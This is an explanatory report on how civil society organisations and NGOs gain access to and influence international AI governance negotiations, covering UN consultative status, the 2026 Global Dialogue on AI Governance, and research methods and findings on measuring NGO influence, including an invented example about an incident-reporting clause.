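# When civil society organisations change the outcome of international AI governance negotiations

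## Where do governments negotiate over AI, and what place do outside organisations have there?

International AI governance consists of the treaties, voluntary commitments and regular meetings through which governments try to agree on how to develop, use and control artificial intelligence. Governments conduct the negotiations, and only they adopt the results. Many outside organisations are also involved, including human rights groups, campaigns against particular weapons, research institutes, universities, companies and their associations. They submit papers, talk to diplomats, speak when the chair allows it, and criticise the outcome in the press. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 1,000 of them took part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026.

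High attendance does not show whether any outside organisations changed what governments agreed. How they could do so depends on who they are, what the rules let them do, and what kind of decision each forum can make.

### Civil society organisations and NGOs

A civil society organisation is a non-profit body, independent of government, that pursues a public or group cause. UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, gives a similar definition, which it traces to a 2004 UN report. That definition includes trade unions, professional associations, social movements, religious organisations and academia, but excludes profit-making and governing activities.

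The UN's more familiar term, NGO (non-governmental organisation), is wider because it also covers business associations within the UN system, according to InforMEA's glossary entry *non-governmental organizations*. The UN has included business since 1946, when it first gave NGOs formal standing. Devex's *UN consultative status for NGOs* lists the International Chamber of Commerce and a world federation of trade unions among the four organisations that received it that year.

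An association of AI companies can be an NGO in UN usage, though it is not a civil society organisation. On its registration page for the 2026 Dialogue, the UN put NGOs, academia and the private sector under one heading and required the same paperwork from all of them. "Stakeholder", the UN's usual word for participants from outside government, also covers all three. The figure of more than 1,000 therefore includes industry as well as campaigners.

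### Consultative status

The oldest formal way for NGOs to gain access to the UN is consultative status, a standing permission from the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), a body of 54 elected states. The current rules are in ECOSOC's *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996), better known as Resolution 1996/31.

An applicant must work on matters within the Council's competence and have aims in line with the UN Charter. It needs a headquarters, an executive officer and a democratically adopted constitution. Its members must control its policies through voting or another democratic and transparent procedure. Most of its money should come from those members or from national affiliates. An organisation that relies mainly on other funding must explain why, to the satisfaction of the Council's Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations,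 and every applicant must declare any government support. Many groups that work on AI policy are set up as research institutes with a handful of donors and no members, and these conditions suit them less well than they suit a federation with branches and subscriptions.

The process is also slow. An organisation must have existed for two years before it can apply, and each year the Committee considers only applications received by 1 June of the previous year. A group founded in December 2026 could apply from December 2028, and the Committee would first consider its application in 2030.

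States make the decision. The Committee, whose members are governments, recommends, and the Council grants or withdraws. (Some Committee members hold applicants up for years with repeated questions, as the human rights organisation ISHR has recorded.)

An organisation's rights then depend on its class. General status is for large membership bodies active across most of the Council's fields, and special status is for organisations with expertise in a few of them. The Roster lists others that can make an occasional useful contribution. Organisations with general or special status may sit as observers at public meetings. The UN circulates their written statements in full up to 2,000 words for general status, and for special status up to 500 words to the Council or 1,500 to its commissions. Organisations with general status can also propose agenda items, but a commission takes one up only if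 two-thirds of the members present and voting agree. Organisations on the Roster may attend meetings in their own field and submit statements when invited.

The resolution does not, however, give NGOs the same participation rights as states, even states that sit outside the Council. At UN conferences, their active participation, "while welcome, does not entail a negotiating role".

Consultative status is also limited to ECOSOC, because it rests on Article 71 of the UN Charter, which concerns only that body. The Charter makes no provision for NGOs in other areas of UN work, as SUNS (1996) reported when the Council adopted the resolution. Both of the UN's new AI bodies belong to the General Assembly, where all 193 member states sit. The Assembly can decide whether to invite outside organisations and on what terms.

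### The steps of access

Access means the opportunities an organisation has to attend, speak, see drafts and meet negotiators. It can be thought of as a series of steps, each bringing the organisation closer to the text that governments will adopt.

The lowest level of participation is attending. Observers learn what each government wants and which one is holding up the negotiations, and they can talk to delegates in the corridor. The next level is speaking, which accredited NGOs may do briefly at UN conferences if the chair allows it and the body consents.

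Seeing a negotiating draft lets an organisation go beyond arguing for general aims. It can ask for the removal of one word, or show a delegate that paragraph 6 undoes paragraph 3. Resolution 1996/31 entitles NGOs to the provisional agenda of the Council and its commissions but not to negotiating drafts, so an organisation often depends on a diplomat willing to pass one on.

Outside organisations can also propose wording. Only governments can table an amendment, so an organisation that wants a sentence in the text looks for a friendly government to table it. The sentence enters the negotiation under that government's name, which makes the organisation's part hard to trace afterwards.

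Outside organisations get the most access when a government puts one of their people on its own delegation. That person can enter rooms closed to observers but must follow the government's instructions. For the 2026 Dialogue, the UN asked each member state to list its delegation in a diplomatic note and let the state choose the names. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society, recommends working through national delegations more loosely, by giving them analysis and pressing them to take strong positions.

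An organisation need not climb these steps in order. Even one without a badge can write a sentence that a government formally proposes. But no step gives an organisation a vote or the power to object, which in many forums matters more than a vote. Under the consensus rule, governments adopt a decision only if none of them objects, so one state can stop what all the others want. An outside organisation that wants to stop a decision has to find a government to object.

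### A map of the forums

The UN came late to AI governance. Until 2026, governments dealt with AI mostly at home, in their regions, or in forums that EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes as comparatively exclusive, such as the G7 and G20 groups of large economies and the OECD. Five venues matter most for outside influence. Two are new UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue). The third is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, which its member states use to discuss autonomous weapons. The fourth is the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, which produced a treaty on AI that opened for signature in 2024. The fifth is the series of AI summits, which has been held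 in the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Output | Place of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | Its founding resolution sets no voting rule | Annual report that prescribes no policy; thematic briefs | Experts can answer the open call for members; the Panel may consult others informally |
| The Dialogue | All 193 UN member states | No negotiated decision at the meeting | Summary by the two co-chairs | Organisations register, submit papers and may speak in some sessions |
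| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | More than 120 states that have joined it | Consensus rule | Binding protocols; non-binding reports and principles | NGOs observe open meetings and speak when the chair invites them |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; others, including the United States, took part in the AI talks | Seeks consensus; its ministers' committee can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote | Treaty, binding on states that ratify it | Admitted observers attend and comment |
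| AI summits | Governments that the host invites | Each government chooses whether to sign | Voluntary declarations; chair's summaries | The host decides whom to hear |

An organisation can work out whom it has to persuade from the decision rule. Under the weapons convention, it has to persuade the most reluctant state, and the support of twenty enthusiastic ones does not help much. At a summit, it has to persuade the host first. The UK government's *Chair's Summary* of the first summit, in 2023, mentions conversations with "a broader group of participants beforehand", hosted by bodies such as the Royal Society and the industry association techUK. Their opportunity to contribute came before the summit, through the host country's own institutions.

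### What the Panel and the Dialogue are for

Both UN bodies grew out of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. After negotiations between governments, the General Assembly created them by consensus on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025), limits both bodies to the non-military domain, so an organisation worried about autonomous weapons has to raise the issue in another forum.

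The Panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. Each year it issues one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report, which it presents at the Dialogue. The Panel can set out what the evidence implies for a policy but cannot tell governments to adopt it. The UN Secretary-General recommends 40 candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may be a UN employee, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest.

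The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, for governments "and all relevant stakeholders" to discuss international cooperation and share experience. The resolution lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in countries' capacity to build and use AI
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
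- the compatibility of different governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Safety is one of seven items, and their stated overall purpose is to help AI serve the UN's development goals and close digital divides.

The Dialogue is "not a negotiating forum", according to the UN's FAQ. It ends with a summary in which the two co-chairs, an ambassador from a developed country and one from a developing country, write up what they heard. Governments do not negotiate the text line by line. The UN presents this as a deliberate design that lets every country take part on an equal footing. Because no single government can formally veto a sentence, the co-chairs can record points from outside organisations that would never survive a consensus negotiation. However, no government has agreed to those points.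 Global Partners Digital concludes that the lack of negotiation reduces the summary's political weight, and it rates the Dialogue as only "partly open" to civil society.

### Where the process is open to influence

The Dialogue does not negotiate a treaty, so an organisation that wants to change something has to influence the decisions made around the meeting. The first of these set its modalities, the rules on who may take part and how. Resolution 79/325 does not define a "relevant" stakeholder or say how long one may speak, and the UN decides the format anew each year. In 2026 an NGO needed a signed nomination letter on official letterhead. The list of required documents did not include proof of consultative status, a much lower requirement than ECOSOC's, but the organisers reviewed every request and excluded individuals who did not represent an organisation. The co-chairs are the people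 to approach about such rules, and a group of organisations did so in April 2026 with a joint letter copied to the member states, Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The co-chairs also set the agenda, since the resolution asks them to identify the main topics. They can add to the resolution's seven subjects, because the word "including" introduces the list. The 2026 co-chairs added none and grouped the seven into four clusters, after a preparatory process that drew 1,532 written submissions. A single paper among that many is unlikely to change the agenda, although it costs little to send and requires no travel.

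Outside organisations are also limited in when they can speak. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue*, the plan for Geneva, set aside two and a half hours for government statements, which outsiders could follow but not join. The plenary sessions for all groups were moderated exchanges among "high-level participants". An ordinary organisation could speak in the four thematic discussions if it had signed up beforehand, but these ran two at a time, so a lone representative could attend only half of them. Chairing a thematic discussion was a better position, and one government and one stakeholder shared that role in each. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported that the co-chairs of the Dialogue had openly invited applications for it.

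The draft note describes the thematic discussions as a source of "possible priority actions" for the summary, so what speakers say there is meant to reach it. The meeting closed on 7 July 2026 and the 18-page summary came out on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). For those two months the whole text depended on two ambassadors and their staff, so there were far fewer people to persuade than in a negotiation among 193 governments.

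Outside organisations can hope to influence which questions the Panel studies, but not to have it endorse their proposals, because it may not prescribe policy. The Panel decides which risks to examine, which working groups to set up and which thematic briefs to write, and the resolution lets it consult outside experts informally. A research institute with good evidence on a neglected risk could plausibly influence these decisions, while a mass campaign is much less likely to.

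The next Dialogue takes place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, alongside the UN's annual forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as its co-chairs.

Resolution 79/325 requires the two co-chairs, unlike their predecessors, to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Governments will have to agree on the resulting text, so this is the closest the process has yet come to a negotiation. The co-chairs must take into account the earlier summary and "contributions from other stakeholders", but the resolution gives those stakeholders no seat in the consultations. At this point, the higher steps of access (a friendly government or a place on a delegation) therefore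 matter more than a badge for the meeting in May.

The common understandings then feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which is due in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). At that review, the General Assembly may also reconsider the terms of reference of both the Panel and the Dialogue, including the rules on who can participate.

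## How can anyone tell that a campaign changed an agreement?

When governments settle their common understandings on AI in 2027, some of the organisations that lobbied them will probably claim credit for parts of the text, and some of those claims may well be right. To confirm one, a researcher has to show that the organisation had influence, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. That requires comparing the actual negotiation with the same negotiation without the campaign, which nobody can observe.

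### Why a welcome outcome proves little

An organisation's activity is a poor guide to its influence, even though badges, speeches and submissions are easy to count. Andresen and Gulbrandsen, writing about green NGOs in climate politics, noted that studies have often confused influence with access, activities or resources. Dür (2008) pointed out in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that an organisation may lobby hard mainly to attract new members. An organisation may also do very little because officials expected its anger and wrote the proposal to suit it. Dür gives the example of European farm policy, where the European Commission is likely to anticipate how farm lobbies will react to any reform.

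A text that matches an organisation's wishes is better evidence, but the match can have other causes. Some governments may have wanted the same wording all along. *Texts*, Allan and Chasek's guide to studying environmental negotiations through their documents, raises this possibility about NGOs' claims of victory. Public opinion or another lobby may have moved the governments instead. Sometimes several causes were each enough to produce the result, which researchers call over-determination. In that case, the agreement would have been the same without the campaign, even if the campaigners worked hard and argued well.

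A campaign may also have succeeded even if the agreement looks disappointing. If an organisation spends two years fighting an exemption for military contractors and wins, the agreement contains no exemption and no sign that anyone proposed one. Organisations can also influence officials before the talks begin, when the officials are deciding what to put in the first draft. A researcher who then sees hardly any lobbying during the talks may wrongly conclude that nobody had influence.

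Participants' own accounts are biased in predictable ways. Allan and Chasek observe that NGOs have reasons to overstate their influence, while governments tend to understate it because they do not want to look swayed by an unelected lobby. In 2019, a coalition of NGOs described a decision on plastics under the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste, as a "ban", but the decision only required prior informed consent for international trade in some single-use plastics.

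Funders can add to the pressure to claim results. *To influence those ‘out there’, change how you work ‘in here’* (Datta, 2025) describes an organisation that worked on the UN's High Seas Treaty and publicised its efforts partly to meet funders' expectations. The paper draws on an internal evaluation and does not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot check its account against the treaty's drafts.

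### Betsill and Corell's framework

Researchers on environmental negotiations most often start from a framework by two political scientists, Betsill and Corell. In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations* (2001), they argued that earlier writers had mostly taken NGO influence for granted. They proposed that influence occurs when NGOs "intentionally transmit information that alters the behavior of negotiators". Their 2008 book, *NGO Diplomacy*, developed the framework and made explicit that the behaviour has to differ from "what would have occurred otherwise".

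The word "intentionally" in the definition excludes a farm lobby that officials fear but have not heard from. The definition is broad in another respect, because an NGO that persuades a delegation to speak up for a clause has altered a negotiator's behaviour, even if the clause then fails and the agreement does not change.

Researchers who use the framework collect several kinds of evidence and check them against each other. *April 5 Reaction Paper for Emily* (Greenspan 2005), a student's summary of the 2001 article, lists primary texts, secondary texts, interviews and the researcher's own observations. In process tracing, researchers put the evidence in chronological order and look for each link between what the NGO did and what the negotiators did next. In counterfactual analysis, they ask what would probably have happened if the NGO had not taken part, which can expose cases where an NGO's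 activity coincided with a result it did not cause.

Giese (2017), in *The Role of NGOs in International Climate Governance*, a student thesis that applies the 2008 version, sets out five indicators, or places to look for an effect. Three concern the process of negotiation and two its outcome. The AI examples here are illustrations:

- **Issue framing:** how negotiators understand the problem, for instance whether they treat AI incidents as a matter of public safety or of consumer complaints.
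- **Agenda setting:** whether a topic such as incident reporting gets on the agenda at all.
- **Positions of key states:** whether an important government changes what it asks for.
- **Procedures in the agreement:** for instance, whether NGOs get a role in carrying it out.
- **Substance of the agreement:** what governments commit themselves to do.

*Public pressure versus lobbying* (Rietig, 2011) explains the three levels of influence that the indicators can yield. Influence is low if the researcher finds no evidence of change on any indicator, moderate if the NGOs changed the process, and high if they shaped the outcome or gained a role in implementing it. "Low" therefore includes organisations that had no effect, and only "high" counts if influence means a different outcome.

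Rietig finds the framework's three levels too coarse and says it does not separate different strategies or stages of a negotiation. She scores NGO representatives inside the conference centre on four more factors: how early they act, how close they are to government delegations, how skilled they are, and how actively they build networks and coalitions. She plots the scores on four axes to form a diamond, and a larger diamond represents more influence. This helps explain why some organisations do better than others, but it is a weaker test of whether one of them changed anything, because a representative who is skilled, well connected and acts early can still lose.

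### Three methods and their errors

Betsill and Corell's approach depends mainly on tracing, which Dür found to be the most common method in research on the European Union. The researcher follows a demand from the organisation's papers through meetings and drafts to the final text, and interviews the people involved.

Indigenous peoples' campaign for a role in the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, is well documented. *Inclusion in Global Environmental Governance* traces it through meetings from 2011 to 2014, using statements, field notes and interviews. In June 2011, the International Indigenous Forum on Biodiversity asked for Indigenous participation in an expert meeting on compliance. By 2012, the experts were discussing whether Indigenous and local communities should have members or observers on the protocol's compliance committee. In 2014, the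 Forum asked for representatives from each UN region. An Indigenous representative recalled support from Ecuador and Mexico and opposition from Canada. Later that year, governments agreed to two permanent observer seats for people nominated by the communities.

That is persuasive evidence, and a member of the secretariat's staff, outside the campaign, called the result a "major win". It is less certain what would have happened without the campaign, because Ecuador and Mexico were longtime allies and might have pressed for some Indigenous role without being asked again.

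Tracing tends to underestimate influence, because a researcher who cannot document one link in the chain may conclude that the link was never there. It also provides no standard for judging how much influence a group had. Dür cites a case study of an oil companies' forum that fiercely opposed a European compensation fund for oil pollution and helped to prevent it. The case study's author still judged the forum not particularly influential, reasoning that it had influenced only technical questions. Dür thought a group that gets what it wants should count as highly influential.

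Instead of following the process, a researcher can measure how close the outcome lies to each actor's stated wishes. One version, which Schneider and Baltz used for 15 European Commission proposals, compares a group's distance from a government's position before and after lobbying. Applied to a treaty text, the formula is:

gain = |group's wish − early draft| − |group's wish − final text|

A positive number means that the text moved towards the group. The method works for many decisions at once and can pick up influence from secret lobbying. But it tends to overestimate influence, because it also gives credit to a group that was merely lucky. (Checking what civil society asked for against the co-chairs' summary of the 2026 Dialogue is a measurement of this kind.)

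A simple count of wins can also make a group look weak when it wins on only a fifth of the issues but on every one it cares about. Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall found in *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* that the choice of distance measure affects the findings.

The simplest method is to ask the participants. *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues, 2015) surveyed more than 400 NGOs and used their own ratings of their influence. Participants may know about conversations that no document records, but a group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down so that opponents do not organise against it. In European trade policy, according to Dür, NGOs complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the power of NGOs.

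Dür recommends combining methods so that their errors offset each other. One combination, the EAR instrument, compares an organisation's view of its own influence with the view of other key players and the researcher's analysis. The instrument does not specify what to do when the three disagree.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical negotiation, governments are drafting a clause on reporting AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system causes serious harm. One NGO also wants reports of near misses, where harm was narrowly avoided.

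| Month | Document | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| March | First draft | States "should encourage" developers to report serious incidents |
| April | Government A's proposal | States "shall require" reports within 30 days |
| May | NGO paper | Mandatory reports within 3 days, including near misses |
| June | Second draft | States "shall require" reports within 30 days |
| July | Government B's proposal | Add near misses; shorten the limit to 15 days |
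| September | Third and final draft | States "shall require" reports within 15 days, including near misses |

Suppose a researcher starts with only the first and final drafts of an agreement and a list showing that an NGO attended the negotiations. One clause is much stronger in the final draft, but nothing connects the change to the NGO, so the researcher cannot yet tell whether the NGO influenced it.

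Then the researcher finds the NGO's paper. The final clause is mandatory and covers near misses, as the NGO asked. It also has a time limit, though a longer one than the NGO proposed. The NGO now looks very influential.

The second draft shows that the clause changed in two steps, and each needs its own explanation. Both changes came after the NGO paper, however, so the conclusion still holds.

Government A's proposal weakens the NGO's claim more. It is dated April, a month before the NGO paper, and already contains the obligation and the 30-day limit. The NGO cannot take credit for the first step unless it had spoken to Government A earlier. It could still have influenced the change between June and September.

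The definition of a near miss in Government B's proposal repeats a sentence from the NGO paper word for word. This is a strong sign that the NGO influenced the proposal, though both could have copied the sentence from an aviation rulebook. Nothing in the paper matches the 15-day limit.

Finally, the researcher interviews Government B's negotiator, who recalls that the ministry had not thought about near misses until the NGO briefed it in June, and that no other delegation had raised them. The 15-day limit came from a bill already before the country's parliament.

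The best conclusion for now is that the NGO got near misses included in the agreement, and that nothing shows it affected the rest of the clause. Without the NGO, governments would probably still have required reports within 15 days, but only of incidents that caused harm. In Betsill and Corell's terms, the NGO changed a key state's position and the substance of the agreement, so its influence on near misses was high. This conclusion still depends heavily on one negotiator's memory, so the researcher should look for a second delegate's account or an email from the time. But governments usually have reason to deny such influence, so the negotiator's admission is stronger evidence than the same claim from the NGO.

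The other methods would have given different answers. On the time limit, the distance formula gives the NGO a gain of 15 days (|3 − 30| − |3 − 15| = 27 − 12 = 15), although the limit came from Government B's bill. In a survey, the NGO might sincerely have claimed credit for the whole clause.

### Unpublished drafts and closed meetings

Negotiations seldom leave a complete record. According to Allan and Chasek, researchers generally have the first version of a text, issued before the meeting, and the final one. Delegates often receive the drafts in between by email or on an intranet, and documents posted online can disappear within months. A surviving draft may not show who wanted what. Square brackets mark words that at least one government objects to, but drafts mostly no longer name the governments behind each option. Participants from outside government face similar gaps during the talks,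 and Greenspan's summary mentions NGOs searching bins and copying machines.

Missing documents can make a campaign look more or less influential than it was. If the researcher in the invented example had only the first draft, the NGO paper and the final draft, the NGO would seem to have won almost everything. Without the interview, a strict researcher might give it no credit. If a government made a proposal in July and withdrew it in August, the proposal would appear in none of the three drafts, so a researcher relying on them would miss a campaign that defeated it.

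Closed meetings make it even harder to tell whether a campaign changed an agreement, especially on the most important subjects. The *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, an independent daily record of environmental talks, is a standard source for researchers, but its writers may not get into the sessions on the most contentious issues, which would leave the least detail on the issues governments bargained over hardest. The 2027 consultations on AI could well have the same problem, because outside organisations have no seat in them.

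Researchers who get inside the negotiations can see more. *Moments of influence in global environmental governance* draws on observation of a UN biodiversity conference and identifies occasions when Indigenous and local community delegates affected the talks, including by shaming. Earlier studies had largely missed such moments. But observers at a conference cannot see what organisations told ministries in the months before it.

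*Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism* (Cafiero, Cointet and Mallard, 2025) proposes that international bodies keep talks confidential while they are under way and, 6 to 12 months after they end, publish successive drafts with the changes marked, along with agendas and non-sensitive minutes. A longer delay would need a concrete security reason that others could review. Each document would show its date and origin and link to the versions before and after it, and the body would log anything it withheld.

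With such a file, researchers could follow a single clause from version to version, see who first proposed each change, and find the proposals that failed. They could do this for hundreds of clauses instead of relying on a few well-documented cases, as they do now. Cafiero and colleagues acknowledge obstacles, including the risk that negotiators will speak less freely and a severe budget crisis in international organisations, some of which have no archive service.

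Even if negotiating drafts were published, a sentence written by an NGO would appear under the name of the government that proposed it, so researchers would still need interviews, preferably before memories fade. Organisations can make their claims more credible by keeping dated records of which diplomat received which paper.

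## Which organisations have influence at the UN?

Good records can show that one organisation affected one clause, but finding out whether influential organisations share traits, such as money, allies or expertise, requires comparing many of them. Tallberg and colleagues did this by surveying more than 400 NGOs, in a study published online in 2015 and in print in 2018. They used "NGO" in the UN's sense, so their results cover business associations and research institutes as well as campaign groups.

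### A trade of information for access

Their theory comes from research on lobbying in American and European politics. Officials often have to decide without knowing what a policy will do or how the people affected will react. Interest groups tend to know more about both, but they need access to officials. Officials therefore let the groups into the process in exchange for information that the officials would otherwise have to pay for or do without.

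Tallberg and colleagues saw no reason why this trade should work differently in international organisations, which rarely have the staff and expertise of a national administration. They also learn about public views mainly through their member governments, unless they give NGOs access, and they often depend on people on the ground to notice that a state is breaking the rules.

In this theory, officials and NGOs both know that an NGO will present its information in a way that suits its cause. Officials try to screen for this, for instance by accrediting groups with recognised expertise, but cannot check everything. They accept some bias because the research is free, so their decisions end up closer to what the NGO wants. Earlier writers had argued instead that an NGO quickly loses influence once negotiators see it as partial.

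If the theory is right, NGOs should have more influence when they supply more information and when they have more access, and supplying information should also help them gain access. Tallberg and colleagues tested these predictions alongside three rival explanations, which attribute influence to money and staff, to alliances with other groups, and to mobilising public opinion.

### The survey

The researchers compiled lists of 3,161 NGOs that dealt with five international organisations, and approached 900 of them between December 2011 and July 2012. They telephoned 303 that were active in the UN's central bodies, which include the General Assembly, the Security Council and ECOSOC, and 223 completed the questionnaire. They sent a web version to 597 NGOs involved in the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the African Union, the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States, and 200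 completed it, for a total of 423.

The researchers looked for the person in each NGO who knew most about its work with the organisation. That person rated the NGO's impact on policy in the body where it was most involved, from 1 (none at all) to 10 (extremely high). The main UN analysis covers the 173 NGOs that answered all the relevant questions, and 45% of them rated their own impact at 6 or more.

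Respondents rated how commonly the NGO supplied policy expertise and how commonly it passed on the views and needs of stakeholders, each from 0 (not at all common) to 3 (very common). The sum of the two ratings, from 0 to 6, measured the information an NGO provided. For access, respondents said whether they had no (0), few (1), some (2) or many (3) opportunities to get involved, formally or informally.

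The researchers then ran a regression, which estimates how much the influence rating differs between NGOs that are one step apart on one feature and alike on the others. The table gives the results of their basic models. Results in bold are statistically significant, meaning that a result at least that far from zero would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship.

| Feature (range of scores) | UN, 173 NGOs | UNEP, 55 NGOs | Three regional organisations, 57 NGOs |
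|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying information (0–6) | **0.38** | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Access (0–3) | **0.52** | **1.09** | **1.28** |
| Number of staff (1–7) | −0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Ties with non-profit bodies (0–3) | 0.22 | −0.56 | **1.41** |
| Ties with for-profit bodies (0–3) | **0.38** | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Mobilising public opinion (0–9) | 0.03 | 0.07 | **−0.27** |

### Results for the UN

The numbers in the table are points of influence per step, and the features have different numbers of steps. To compare them, one has to go from the lowest score to the highest:

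- information: 6 steps × 0.38 = 2.28, or about 2.3 points
- access: 3 steps × 0.52 = 1.56, or about 1.6 points

An NGO that very commonly supplies both kinds of information would therefore rate its influence about 2.3 points higher than one that supplies neither, if they had the same access and were otherwise alike. Given the standard errors, the gain could be anywhere from about 1 to 3.6 points for information, and from 0.7 to 2.4 for access. All six features together explain about a quarter of the variation in the ratings, so the model leaves most of the difference between influential and uninfluential NGOs unexplained.

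Supplying information also seems to help indirectly, by increasing access. In a second analysis, NGOs that supplied more information had more access, and those with more access reported more influence. This fits the idea that NGOs trade information for access. But Tallberg and colleagues found no significant evidence for their further expectation that information would matter more for NGOs with good access. NGOs with little access appeared to gain about as much influence from supplying more information as those with a lot.

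Size made little difference to how NGOs rated their own influence. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, an NGO with more than 200 staff would rate itself only about half a point above one with two or fewer. This is encouraging for a small research institute, although the NGOs surveyed had already established some connection with the UN. About half of those that declined the telephone survey cited a lack of resources, so the poorest groups may be missing from the sample.

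The findings on alliances are uncertain. Ties with for-profit bodies were associated with more influence and ties with non-profits were not, but 83% of the UN group commonly worked with non-profits. That left few others to compare them with, and the margin of error is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for business ties. The business result is also no longer significant once the researchers account for the subjects each NGO works on. They interpret it as a sign that coalitions between non-profit and for-profit organisations help, but some of the NGOs in the sample were business associations, which routinely deal with companies.

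Mobilising public opinion through the press, social media or protest had no significant effect. The researchers also interviewed 19 diplomats and UN officials, and 87% of respondents attributed NGOs' impact to expertise, information on stakeholders' views and informal contacts. Interviewees described public mobilisation as common but ineffective, and a French representative said a loud message is useless if it cannot fit into the diplomatic process. Such testimony needs some caution because governments tend to understate NGOs' influence.

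Timing seemed to matter as well. NGOs that worked on formulating policy rated their influence 0.61 points higher than those that did not, and NGOs that worked on the decision itself rated it 0.68 points higher. The result for formulation is significant only at the 10% level. NGOs that worked on carrying out or monitoring policy had no such advantage.

### UNEP and the regional organisations

Access is the only feature with a significant effect in all three columns of the table, and its effect is larger outside the UN's central bodies. In the study's simulations, going from no opportunities for access to many adds about 3.3 points at UNEP and 3.6 in the regional organisations.

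At UNEP, NGOs that supplied information tended to have more access, and through it more influence, but supplying information had no clear direct effect on influence. In the regional organisations, it had no detectable effect, either directly or through access. In those organisations, NGOs with close ties to other non-profits reported more influence, while those that relied on public opinion reported less. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that NGOs turn to the public when they cannot get heard inside the organisation. If so, not being heard would explain both the campaigning and the low influence.

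NGOs at the Council of Europe, which adopted the 2024 AI treaty, rated their influence 2.7 points lower than otherwise similar NGOs at the African Union. With only 57 NGOs across three organisations, this gap may be due more to which NGOs replied than to the Council itself.

Information counted for less in the regional organisations, and the researchers suggest this may be because NGOs there worked more on human rights and security, subjects on which states guard their sovereignty and may leave outsiders less room. But the difference in security work is small (36% of NGOs in the regional organisations, against 29% at the UN), and direct tests give this explanation little support. At the UN, NGOs that worked on security or human rights rated their influence about the same as others did. At UNEP, those working on security reported more influence, while those working on human rights reported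 less.

The UNEP figures come from a model with 14 features and only 34 NGOs. In that model, information and staff size are also significant, and the coefficient for ties with non-profits is strongly negative, which contradicts the regional result. With so few NGOs for so many features, a handful of different respondents could have changed these results.

### How far to trust the ratings

Tallberg and colleagues checked in several ways whether groups overstated or understated their own influence. Groups that depend on membership fees did not rate themselves significantly higher than other groups, and business associations gave themselves almost the same average rating as non-profits. The 19 officials did not see a consistent difference between these kinds of NGO either. Tallberg and colleagues also cite studies of the Danish parliament and the US Congress in which self-ratings agreed well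 with other measures of influence.

These checks make it less likely that one kind of NGO inflated its ratings more than another, but the ratings could still be too high if all the NGOs exaggerated to a similar degree. The checks also do not address the problem that the same person rated both an NGO's access and its influence. Someone who feels positive about the UN, or about their own job there, may score both too high, and that alone would produce a link between the two.

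The survey also took place only once, so it cannot show whether access or influence came first. Officials may invite an NGO to more meetings because it is already influential. NGOs also gravitate towards institutions that offer them larger roles, according to *NGO participation in global governance institutions* (Henry, Sundstrom and colleagues, 2019), which mapped 7,528 NGO participants across 42 institutions. This tendency was strongest among NGOs from poorer and less democratic countries. Tallberg and colleagues asked each NGO about the body in which it was most involved, which is probably one where it had already been welcomed and had some success.

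The answers are about 15 years old. The new AI Dialogue belongs to the General Assembly, but the published results combine the Assembly with the UN's other central bodies, including the Security Council and the Secretariat. Tallberg and colleagues suggested that the next step was to test the theory against measures of actual influence.

### Evidence from agreements

Researchers can avoid relying on self-ratings by looking at what governments signed. *The impact of environmental interest groups in international negotiations* (Böhmelt and Betzold, 2013) analysed environmental regimes from 1946 to 1998, using a database in which experts had scored the depth of each one from 1 to 5. A deep regime has many specific rules compared with what the problem requires. The experts' instructions give the example of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer after governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992.

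Böhmelt and Betzold found deeper commitments where environmental groups had more access and where more of them took part. The two factors did not combine as the researchers had expected, which bears on the problem of crowding. They measured access by the most advanced role any environmental group held, such as observer or member of a national delegation, and they excluded business. Their result therefore supports the finding on access without relying on self-reported success.

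The study also has weaknesses. The researchers do not claim to show cause. They checked whether deep commitments might attract NGOs and found evidence only for the reverse, but that check depends on assumptions about which factors affect one and not the other. The experts' scores were also not very consistent. For most items, their agreement scored at least 0.2, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. If two experts would agree half the time by luck, a score of 0.2 means that they agreed 60% of the time.

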